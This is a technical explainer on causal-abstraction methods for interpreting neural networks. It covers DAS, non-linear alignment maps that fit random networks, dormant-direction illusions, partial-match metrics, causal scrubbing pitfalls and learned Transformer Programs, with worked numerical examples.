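| Neurons | Accuracy without intervention | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Size for each position |
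|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

DAS found subspaces in equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so small size alone can't explain its failure here. Decoding the whole sequence at once also failed on the 64-neuron networks, even with non-linear probes, but decoders that removed one token at a time succeeded.

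The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because an intervention that assumes storage by size also appears to work in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position. The researchers suspect that the gates in large networks close in a similar enough order for the scaling to imitate them. A successful non-linear intervention therefore doesn't show on its own that a network stores its variables by size. For the small networks, the gates and the failed linear searches also support that conclusion.

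An onion representation is suited to reading items in a fixed order, not to looking up any item at any time. Csordás and colleagues found it only in small GRUs and did not test transformers.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter and colleagues, contains a proof that non-linear maps can fit far too much. If an analyst may use any invertible function, she can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

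- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give one to each variable and still have a spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

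The two-neuron network used earlier to explain DAS is small enough to show how the proof works. It outputs "true" if both inputs are 1, which it detects by checking whether h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. An absurd program for the same task copies the first input and compares the copy with the original. If they differ, it outputs "true". If they match, it checks whether both inputs are 1. The copy always matches the original on ordinary inputs, so the program gives the right answers, but nothing in the network makes this comparison.

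The analyst can match them anyway. She gives the activations for [0, 0], [0, 1], [1, 0] and [1, 1] the new coordinates (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first coordinate stands for the copy, and the second is the spare. With [0, 0] as the base and [1, 0] as the source, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (3, 1). In the program, the copy is now 1 while the first input is still 0, so the output should be "true".

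No input has the coordinates (3, 1), so the analyst can choose which activation vector they stand for. She chooses h1 = 2 and h2 = 2, which add up to 4, and the network outputs "true".

Of the 12 mixed pairs like this one, the program requires "true" for nine and "false" for three, and the plane has enough unused points on each side of the line h1 + h2 = 1.8 to hold them. The map therefore acts as a lookup table for the program's answers, and IIA is 100% on all 16 pairs of base and source.

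The general proof builds such a table layer by layer. If the inputs can be listed, so can the activations they produce, but a continuous coordinate has too many values to list. So there are always enough labels for the existing activations and enough unused activations for the mixed ones.

The second assumption seems realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost certainly gives different inputs different activations. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced identical activations in a trained equality network. The third assumption can fail in language models, because there may be tokens that no activation can make the most likely, although earlier work suggests this is rare.

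The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Training might not find it, and a map that amounts to a lookup table might not work on new inputs.

### Random networks that pass

Sutter and colleagues also tested how close trained maps come to the theorem's result. They compared groups of neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but invertible by design.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations matched the first layer well and the third layer poorly, as in the original DAS experiments. Reversible networks reached almost perfect IIA in all three layers, which removed the difference between layers that had suggested where the network stores the two relations.

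Reversible networks also reached over 80% IIA on equality networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. An untrained network still preserves its inputs in its activations, so a flexible map can compute the relations itself and then produce activations that lead to the required output.

Geiger and colleagues ran a similar check with rotations in 2023. IIA rose above chance only when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A very wide random layer computes many arbitrary functions of its input, so some rotation is more likely to yield directions that happen to work.

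The language model experiment used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John in the MIB benchmark. The program has one variable, which records whether the first or second name is repeated, and uses it to choose the other name. With reversible networks as maps, IIA was 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest models learned the task. The program also matched the smaller models, but less well after training than before.

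The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. IIA was nearly perfect both before and after that point when the alignment map was an eight-layer reversible network. It rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy when the map was a rotation, although it was sometimes higher than the accuracy.

In a further experiment, the researchers chose which algorithm each network would follow. The input was three pairs of vectors, and the answer was "true" if the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm first checks the left and middle pairs together, then the middle and right pairs together. The other checks the middle pair separately from the outer two. The researchers trained one network to follow each algorithm and tested both algorithms on both networks.

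| Program the network was trained to follow | IIA for that program, rotation | IIA for the other program, rotation | Difference with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check overlapping pairs together | about 1.00 | about 0.75 | almost none |
| Check the middle pair separately | about 1.00 | about 0.65 | almost none |

These results are stronger evidence than those from random networks because they come from the layer where the network was trained to hold the variables. The correct answer was therefore known, and it could be identified with rotations but not with the more flexible map.

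Even so, real maps don't achieve what the theorem proves possible. On hierarchical equality, the program that stores the first object had an IIA of about 50% with every kind of map. A reversible network trained on 1,000 examples reached an IIA above 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it reached no more than 55%, even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof requires.

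### Swaps that wake an idle pathway

Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an illusion that involves two directions. One varies with the variable's value but has no effect on the output. The other affects the output but is dormant, meaning it hardly changes on ordinary inputs. Swapping activations along a direction between them can use the first to activate the second and so change the output.

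Suppose a layer has three neurons and the network simply returns its input x:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 2 h2 + h3.

On ordinary inputs, the answer comes entirely from h3. The output does not depend on h1, and h2 is always 0. The next table shows what happens when the base input is 3 and the source input is 7.

| Direction swapped | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 only | (7, 0, 3) | 3 |
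| h2 only | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| h3 only | (3, 0, 7) | 7 |
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | (5, 2, 3) | 7 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ by 4 along h1, and the swap splits this difference equally between h1 and h2. The output counts h2 twice, so it rises by 4, to the source's value. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs. DAS would give this direction a perfect score, although the network never uses it to carry x.

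A larger swap exposes the problem in this example. Replacing both h1 and h2 gives (7, 0, 3), and the output stays at 3. If the halfway direction carried the variable, swapping a plane that contains it should change the output too. This check won't catch every case because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, an analyst can add directions that hardly vary with the variable and get a larger subspace with the same illusion. They expect a high-dimensional activation space to contain such directions.

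In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed that this is a basic flaw in subspace interventions. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that the illusions may result from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

The example supports the second point. The halfway direction counts as storing x if "x is stored here" means only that changing the direction changes the output as changing x would, but not if the phrase describes how the network computes its answer on ordinary inputs. Most explanations of a network are meant in the second sense, so analysts still need a way to detect directions that fit only the first.

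### Activations the network never has

In the last row of the table, h2 is 2, a value that no input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines how often interventions produce unnatural activations and when those activations matter.

Some points outside the natural region are unavoidable. On the digit circle described earlier, for example, copying a single coordinate produced points off the circle. The paper proves that combining coordinates from different inputs in every possible way will produce some points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

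Experiments also tested three methods in practice: moving activations along an average difference, replacing them with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. All three moved activations further from their normal distribution than expected from ordinary variation between samples. This doesn't mean the methods' conclusions are wrong.

An unnatural activation is harmless if it doesn't affect anything relevant to the analyst's claim. In the three-neuron example, changing h1 has no effect because its output weight is zero. Similarly, an unusually large coordinate doesn't matter if later layers use only its sign. But the activation may still mislead the analyst about a calculation between the intervention and the output.

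The paper describes two harmful kinds. One is the idle pathway that produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. The other is a change in behaviour that would appear only in a context different from the test's.

The paper's remedy is a penalty called the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps activations closer to natural ones after a swap. Applied to Boundless DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters, it reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. A modified version, which applies the penalty only to the dimensions that carry the causal variables, improved interventions in artificial tasks on inputs unlike those used for training. The paper presents this as a first step.

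In the three-neuron example, a distance penalty would help, but it would not isolate h3. The illusory halfway direction leaves the activations 2.45 from the nearest natural point. A direction halfway between h1 and h3 also gives the right output, and it produces (7, 0, 7), exactly the activations the network has on the source input. The penalty would therefore favour this direction, which includes h3 and avoids the dormant neuron. Swapping h3 alone gives (3, 0, 7), which is 2.83 from the nearest natural point, so it would be penalised more than the illusory direction.

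A penalty for straying from natural activations would not prevent the lookup table. In the two-neuron network, the input [1, 1] produces h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28, and every point within 0.05 of that activation also gives "true". The analyst could place all nine of the mixed pairs that require "true" inside that circle, and the other three next to an activation that gives "false". The penalty would be close to zero, and IIA would still be 100%.

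### Which changes of coordinates keep the variables

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, asked how far an analyst can change a network's coordinates without losing an existing match. In their setting, each program variable has its own block of coordinates, and interventions replace whole blocks.

Two kinds of change are provably always safe. The first applies any invertible function, linear or not, within a block. The second moves coordinates to new positions, as long as the analyst tracks which variable each belongs to. Any change that isn't a combination of these will break at least one possible match.

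A change of coordinates that mixes blocks can fail even though it loses no information. Suppose two bits, x1 and x2, each have their own block. The new coordinates are y1, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. Setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1. The value written to y1 depends on the current state, whereas an ordinary intervention sets a coordinate to a constant. Reading x1 also requires both coordinates, so the two variables are no longer stored separately.

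Some mixtures are harmless for a particular program. Suppose a variable records only whether x1 and x2 differ. Flipping both bits whenever a third bit, from another block, is 1 leaves the variable unchanged, because the flips cancel. Zaghw and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a mixture outside the safe class will break some match, which may not be the one an analyst cares about.

In a small experiment with artificial data, autoencoders were trained independently, and functions were learned to translate each block of one into the corresponding block of another. Interventions had approximately the same effects when translated from one autoencoder to another.

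For DAS, this means that the choice of coordinates inside a subspace doesn't matter. If an eight-dimensional subspace holds an equality relation, bending or rotating the coordinates within it doesn't break the match. The lookup table is different because each of its coordinates identifies the entire input, which mixes all the variables together. But the theorem assumes blocks that already match a program, so an analyst can't use it to check whether she chose the right blocks.

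### Limiting the map

Requiring the map to be linear rules out the lookup table, because a rotation applies the same transformation to every activation and can't assign each mixed pair its own output. It also rules out onion representations. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is some reason to think the variables are linear, but they have no general argument for assuming this. Linear maps can still produce the dormant-neuron illusion, and giving them more freedom can make it harder to tell programs apart. In the counting networks described earlier, replacing rotations with arbitrary invertible linear maps made two different programs fit almost equally well.

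Another option is to allow non-linear maps but limit their complexity. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice and proposed reporting accuracy alongside complexity, or measuring how short a description the probe allows. Such a limit could admit onion representations. For a GRU with 64 neurons, the onion intervention needs 30 vectors of 64 numbers and four scaling numbers per neuron, or 2,176 numbers, while a rotation matrix has 4,096 entries. A table with an entry for every mixed pair would soon exceed any reasonable limit. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy should justify a more complex map.

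Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training data only if the inputs differ from that data in what the maps memorised. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training set. When the researchers tested with different names, the flexible map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, IIA remained perfect with the flexible map and fairly high with a rotation. The random equality networks, however, reached over 80% on newly drawn vectors, so ordinary test data didn't expose the problem there.

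Testing on new names can distinguish a trained model from a random one, but it doesn't show that the program being tested is the right one. The networks trained to follow a known program would allow a stricter test. Researchers could fit flexible maps for the correct program and an incorrect one on one kind of input, then check whether only the correct program still matches on another kind.

Fitting the same kind of map to a randomly initialised network shows how much of the IIA comes from the map's own flexibility. If the random network scores as high as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what training produced. This control would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps on the Pythia task, and it is a useful check on rotations in very wide layers. It is less useful for detecting idle pathways, because a trained network may have a dormant direction that its random counterpart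 lacks. The analyst has to find those by checking whether the values created by the swap, such as the 2 in h2, ever occur on ordinary inputs.

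## What a partial match between network and causal model shows

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 85% means that the network gave the causal model's answer after 85 of every 100 swaps. This average doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or all come from one kind of input that the network handles differently.

### Two networks that score 85%

Suppose an analyst studies two networks that add three numbers, using swaps to test whether one component in each stores the sum of the first two. In both networks, 15% of the swaps fail. The failures in the first network have no pattern. In the second, swaps fail exactly when the source input contains a negative number, perhaps because this network adds negative numbers in another component.

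| Measure | Scattered failures | Failures on negative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| IIA on all swaps | 85% | 85% |
| IIA when the source has no negative number | 85% | 100% |
| IIA when the source has a negative number | 85% | 0% |
| Largest error on any swap (0 for a match, 1 for a mismatch) | 1 | 1 |
| Failure rate for the worst source, over many bases | about 15% | 100% |

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, defined several ways to measure a partial match. They define the error as the distance between the two results that constructive abstraction requires to be equal. The worst-case version takes the largest error:

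worst-case error = max over i and b of d( τ(L on b after i), H on b after ω(i) ),

where b is an input, i is an intervention, d is the distance and the other symbols are as before. The program is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if this error is at most α, and a tolerance of 0 requires an exact match. The 2025 definition by Geiger and colleagues, described earlier, allows an average over both inputs and interventions instead. If d is 0 when the final answers match and 1 when they differ, this average error is 1 − IIA.

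The two networks in the example have the same average error, and each fails completely at least once, so neither the overall average nor the largest error distinguishes them. Beckers and colleagues also define a mixed version, which averages the error over inputs for each intervention and then takes the highest of those averages. This version, shown in the last row of the table, does distinguish the networks. Another version, for analysts who care mainly about large errors, reports how often the error exceeds a threshold under the worst intervention.

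The worst case can also be too strict, because it may be an unlikely way of carrying out an intervention. Someone could bring a room to an average of 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people setting the temperature don't usually consider this. Beckers and colleagues therefore allow an average over the different ways of carrying out an intervention, weighted by how likely each is.

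An average applies only to the distribution it was computed on. If 40% of inputs contained a negative number, IIA would stay at 85% for the network with scattered failures but fall to 60% for the other network. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) propose a compromise for causal models in general, which averages over interventions but takes the worst result over all input distributions within a certain distance of the observed one.

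### Using different programs for different inputs

If a network handles some inputs differently from others, an explanation of it can do the same. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They tested seven programs as possible explanations of the network. Three each store one of the numbers, three each store the sum of two numbers, and one stores the total. For each program and layer, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the stored value in a subspace of all the tokens' activations together.

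Up to layer 4, the programs that store a single number matched well, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the program that stores the total matched. Between those layers, the other six programs matched only partly, and the best of them were those that store the sum of the first two numbers or the third number alone. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that this order arises because GPT-2 has access to the first number when it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

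The program that stores the total, which Pîslar and colleagues call trivial, matched the network perfectly at every layer, including layers where the network had not computed a total. A subspace that carries all three numbers passes this test, because swapping all three also swaps their total.

They take the partial matches in the middle layers as a sign that the network is in different states on different inputs. Their combined program has a rule that chooses which intermediate variable, if any, to use for each input. It might store the sum of the first two numbers on some inputs, the sum of the last two on others, and go straight to the answer on the rest. Inputs in the last group have no intermediate variable, so the program contains no hypothesis about them that could be false.

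This creates a trade-off between IIA and the number of inputs the program explains. For the network that fails on negative numbers, the analyst could apply her program to every input and get an IIA of 85%, or apply it only to inputs without negative numbers and get 100%. The method looks for the combination of programs that explains the most inputs at a required IIA. On the addition task and a Boolean logic task, combined programs explained more inputs than single programs did at every level of IIA.

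### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

The analyst may not know in advance which kinds of input to separate. Geiger and colleagues faced this problem in their 2021 BERT experiment. They drew a graph with a point for each example and a line between two examples if swaps succeeded in both directions. They then looked for the largest group in which every pair was joined by a line.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turned this idea into a four-step procedure:

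1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not count against the program.
2. Find a component or subspace that partly matches the variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Test every pair of inputs in both directions and search for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs succeed. The search starts from the ten inputs with the most successful partners and adds others one at a time. It can then look for another bucket among the remaining inputs.
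4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

On a sample of 100 inputs, about 72% of pairs would succeed in each of the two adding networks. But in the network that fails on negative numbers, the 85 inputs without negative numbers would form a single group in which every pair succeeds. In the network with scattered failures, the largest such group would probably have about 16 inputs.

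Li and colleagues first tried the procedure on a version of GPT-2 Small trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple comparisons between tokens. They began with a program whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a partial match at an early location, with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs split into two buckets according to whether "P and Q" was true.

This pattern suggests that the location stores only R. When "P and Q" is false, R is the answer, so swapping R works perfectly. If P, Q and R are each true half the time, swapping R gives the predicted answer whenever the source's R is true. When the source's R is false, the swap works only if "P and Q" has the same value in the base and the source, which happens in 5/8 of cases. The expected IIA is therefore ½ + ½ × 5/8, or 81%, which fits the observed score. Li and colleagues then repeated the procedure on "P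 and Q" and found that it split according to P. Together with the locations DAS found for the other variables, this result supported the original formula over "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which always gives the same answer.

In the second task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then had to say who had filled a particular container. The program proposed for this task finds the position of the relevant sentence and retrieves the name from there. Only 24% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The successful bucket mostly contained questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while questions about the six in between mostly fell outside it. Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by examining each position by hand.

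A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used latents from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%. A full comparison would also need the number of inputs each classifier selects, because a stricter classifier can raise IIA by selecting fewer.

The third task was to change a city's language in Llama-3.1 8B using multi-task DAS. IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs succeeded in both directions. The procedure found one bucket of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

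### When the groups fit too easily

The scores for the language buckets are not good evidence that the subspace stores language. If both cities are English-speaking, the program predicts that the answer stays "English" after the swap, so a swap that does nothing would pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages and loses finer distinctions, but a swap with almost no effect on any city would also succeed within a language and fail across languages.

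The same problem affects one bucket in the logic task. When "P and Q" is true, the answer is always "true", so no swap within that bucket should change it. The sentence task provides better evidence, because its successful bucket contains four positions and most swaps within it should change the answer. Counting only swaps that should change the answer would make the three tasks easier to compare.

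Searching for groups can also find one with a perfect score even when the failures are scattered. The group of about 16 inputs in the first adding network would have an IIA of 100%, although its members have nothing in common. A group with a single input always scores 100%.

Combined programs have a similar weakness. Suppose an analyst has seven wrong programs for a yes-or-no task, and each matches a given swap half the time by chance. If she tests an input with one source, at least one program will match in 99% of cases, but this falls to 0.7% if she requires a program to match on ten sources. Testing each input with many sources therefore reduces the risk of choosing programs that match by luck.

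Li and colleagues' classifier can also help check whether the failures are scattered. If they are, nothing about a new input predicts whether its swaps will succeed, so the inputs the classifier selects will fail as often as the rest. This check doesn't protect against alignment maps flexible enough to match even random networks, because every score within a bucket depends on the map. Li and colleagues also note that they mostly tested programs with one variable, and that large successful buckets may be harder to find when several variables interact.

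### Answers, probabilities and loss

IIA treats an answer with a probability of 51% the same as one with 99%. It can therefore miss large changes in the network's output, just as it can miss errors from binning a continuous value. A more detailed measure compares logits, the scores that a network turns into probabilities. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) relates the two kinds of measure when the simplified model also produces logits:

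share of mismatched answers ≤ share of swaps with a margin of at most 2ε + share of swaps with a logit difference above ε.

The margin is the gap between the network's highest and second-highest logits. Suppose these are 5 and 3, and the simplified model's logits all differ from the network's by less than 1. The simplified model's logit for the network's top answer is then above 4 and its other logits are below 4, so the two models give the same answer. If 10% of swaps have a margin of 2 or less, and 3% have a logit difference above 1, the two models can give different answers on at most 13% of swaps.

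The choice of measure matters more when each swap replaces more of the network. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each swap replaced some of the hidden units' values with their values from another image. When each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, scores based on matching answers and on KL divergence were all between 0.94 and 0.99, and the two measures were statistically indistinguishable. When the chance was 50%, the score was 0.67 based on matching answers and 0.58 based on KL divergence, a difference too large to attribute to sampling.

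Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, with shuffled labels as the baseline:

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − model's loss).

The result can be negative or exceed 100%. Redwood Research prefers comparing average loss to comparing full outputs because part of a network's output may be noise. If full outputs were compared, an explanation of why a model performs well would have to account for that noise too.

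However, the average loss can stay the same while the outputs change, as in the earlier example with two bits. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that adds several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, and then wrongly adds 2 to the total. Its average error is 2, and the shuffled error is 6. Under the false hypothesis that the model ignores the last number, scrubbing replaces that number at random. The error stays at 2 in half of cases, falls to 0 in a quarter and rises to 4 in a quarter. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

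Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own outputs would expose this error. A reader of the Redwood appendix suggested this check, and one of the appendix's authors replied that it would not catch every mistake. If a model computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis that mentions only one sin(x) gives the right output but misses two components that cancel.

### A false hypothesis that improves the score

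Redwood Research describes a game in which scrubbing makes a model look much better than it is. The model receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Half the games are EASY and half are HARD.

| Game | Correct guess | Wrong guess | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

A random guess earns 0.5 on average in an EASY game and loses 5 in a HARD one. The model therefore guesses when the game is EASY and answers "I don't know" when it is HARD, for an average score of 0.25.

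The false hypothesis is that the model makes its usual guess in EASY games but gives the correct answer in HARD ones. Causal scrubbing may replace an input with any other input that has the same output under the hypothesis. Suppose a HARD game has the correct answer 1. Half of its replacements are HARD games whose correct answer is 1, where the model outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half are EASY games in which the model guesses 1. Scrubbing uses that guess as the answer to the original HARD game, where it is correct and scores 10. The average score in HARD games rises from 0 to 5.

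The average score on EASY games falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because half of the guesses become "I don't know". The overall score is still (5 + 0.25)/2 = 2.625, more than ten times the model's real score, because the hypothesis uses the correct answers to choose the replacements.

A score this far above the model's own would make an analyst suspicious. But if an omission elsewhere in the hypothesis lowers the score, the gain could offset that loss, and the total might look right.

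To address this, Redwood proposes the challenge described earlier, in which a second person, the adversary, adds details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis allows a swap only if both the original and the addition allow it. Here, the adversary could add that the model treats EASY and HARD games differently. Scrubbing can then replace HARD games only with HARD games, on which the model always outputs "I don't know", and EASY games only with EASY games on which it outputs the same guess. The score returns to 0.25, which shows that the original hypothesis is false.

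A related idea, from the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, is to choose the most damaging swaps that the hypothesis allows instead of random ones. In the example of the model that adds 2, the analyst would always replace the last number with 1, which would raise the average error from 2 to 3 and lower the loss recovered to 75%. According to the post, this should prevent errors from cancelling but may reveal less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

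Neither remedy guarantees that a surviving hypothesis is true. Redwood suspects that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. Redwood also has no settled way to reward specific explanations over vague ones, and it expects that explanations produced this way may be too complicated for people to understand.

### How many swaps a claim needs

If 85 out of 100 randomly chosen swaps succeed, the true IIA could be well above or below 85%. Asiaee uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to calculate how many swaps an analyst needs:

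n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true value. With δ at 5%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 738 swaps and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. With only 100 swaps, the interval runs from 71% to 99%. An exact calculation for yes-or-no results narrows it to about 76% to 91%.

The formula assumes the swaps are independent. Testing every pair among 100 inputs in both directions gives 9,900 swaps, but each input appears in 198 of them, so they contain less information than 9,900 independent swaps would. An average can also be precise even when the swaps include no example of a rare failure. If the program fails on a kind of source that makes up 0.1% of inputs, 738 random swaps have a 48% chance of including none of them.

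Analysts often check the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the analyst checks. In one kind, the analyst imagines a gambler betting against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler betting against it has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The analyst can rule out any value for which the gambler does this.

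This method needed far fewer swaps than a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality. One simplified digit network kept the 256 of 512 hidden units that varied most. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the network's estimated fidelity (here, the same as IIA) was 0.99.

| Claim | Swaps needed with betting | Swaps needed with Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of at least 0.90 | 64 | 1,141 |
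| Fidelity of at least 0.95 | 252 | 6,888 |

When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same simplified network scored 0.69, and none of the simplified networks reached 0.90. A statistical guarantee therefore applies only to the kind of swap the analyst tested.

Asiaee's method also lets the analyst search for failures without distorting the average. In the adding example, she could draw half of her sources from inputs with negative numbers, which make up only 15% of all inputs. She would then multiply each result from a negative-number source by 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 and each of the others by 0.85/0.5 = 1.7. The estimated failure rate is still 15%, but she sees many more failures and can look for a pattern in them. In the digit experiments, this kind of sampling was better for finding failures than for confirming high scores.

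Asiaee states that these guarantees apply only to the estimate. They do not show that the chosen measure is the right one or that the program describes how the network works.

### Checking more than the final answer

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, object that IIA uses only the answer that the causal model gives after a swap and never examines the model's variables or mechanisms. For example, the two formulas for P, Q and R predict the same answer whenever the analyst swaps P alone, so a perfect IIA for P supports both equally.

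Swapping intermediate variables can distinguish the two formulas. Suppose only Q is true in the base input and only P is true in the source input. Copying the value of "P and Q" from the source makes the first formula output "false", while copying the value of "P or R" makes the second output "true". Testing every intermediate variable therefore answers part of the objection.

Muratore and Mathis train a subspace without writing a full program. For a multiple-choice question, the researcher lists the four answer labels and states that a swap should make the network choose the same position on the base as on the source. If the network gives the second label a probability of 70% and the others 5% each, the relative probability of the second position is 0.70/0.85, or 82%. Training makes the relative probabilities after the swap match those on the source, and doesn't require knowing the correct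 answers.

On the MIB benchmark, this method did about as well as supervised alignment given the same amount of data and training. A high IIA on these tasks therefore doesn't depend on specifying the program's internal steps, which supports the objection. However, the researcher sometimes still has to solve the task. To study the carry in addition, for example, they have to list which sums produce a carry and which don't.

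An analyst can check the internal steps during the same swap. In the earlier adding example, replacing the intermediate sum 4 with 9 should change the total from 9 to 14. If a later component is supposed to store the total, she can compare its activation after the swap with its activation on ordinary inputs that sum to 14. If the final answer is right but the activation does not match, the network probably produced the answer by another route.

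## Networks built or decompiled so that each variable has its own place

An analyst who designs a network can choose where each variable goes, so she doesn't have to search for it. If the network already exists, she can try to rewrite it as a program that keeps the variables separate, even though the network's activations mix them. Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly on small networks.

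### Transformer Programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, changed the transformer so that software can convert the trained network directly into Python. In a Transformer Program, each attention head and multilayer perceptron writes to its own coordinates in the residual stream instead of adding to a shared total. It selects whole variables to read, such as the current token or an earlier head's output, and can't read a mixture of them.

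A variable with k possible values occupies k coordinates, with a 1 for its current value and 0 for the others. An attention head compares a variable at the current position with a variable at other positions, using a learned rule that pairs each value of the first with one value of the second. It then copies a variable from the nearest position that fits the rule. Some heads instead count the positions that fit the rule. The perceptrons act as lookup tables.

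In the simplest experiment, the network read a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and had to output the number that had followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, here 1. The network had two layers with one head each. The first head copied each token to the next position, so the position of the 1 also held an "a". The second head attended from the final "a" to the position that held a copied "a" and took the token from there. The network answered every test sequence correctly. Its residual stream contained four variables (the token, its position and the outputs of the two heads), each with ten possible values, for a total of 40 coordinates.

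Each choice begins training as a blend of its possible options, and training gradually sharpens the blend, much as Boundless DAS sharpens its mask. After training, the software keeps the most likely option for each choice.

On seven algorithmic tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens, the best programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five, and the worst result was 75.7%, for ranking tokens by how often they occur. On a test of finding names in news sentences, the Transformer Program had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a small standard transformer. But standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. Friedman and colleagues attribute this mainly to training, because for many tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand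 but training failed to find one.

### Correct variables and wrong answers

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 of these networks on nine tasks and found that the usual scores overstated the networks' performance. Earlier work had measured the share of correct output tokens, and Lee and colleagues also measured the share of answers that were entirely correct.

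| Task | Correct tokens | Correct complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Matching brackets, two types | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These are the best networks for each task, before any changes to the training data. Better training data and larger networks later raised the results to 76.3% for addition and 57.6% for frequency ranking, although the test set for frequency ranking had also changed.

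Because the variables have names, Lee and colleagues could trace individual mistakes. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the correct ranking is [4, 3, 1], but one program returned [4, 4, 1]. A head had correctly counted four 4s and stored the count in its own variable. The program chooses each answer by adding contributions from all its variables. The contributions for second place were as follows.

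| Contribution | Score for answer 3 | Score for answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the count of 4s | 15.9 | 15.8 |
| Count of 4s | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Total | 7.3 | 14.4 |

Without the count, the program would have narrowly chosen 3, the correct answer. A probe or a reader of the code would find a clean variable for the number of 4s, and an intervention would confirm that it affects the answer, but the error comes from how the last step weighs that count against everything else. The program had more than 2,000 lines and 96 learned heads and perceptrons. Lee and colleagues explained some of its errors but did not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

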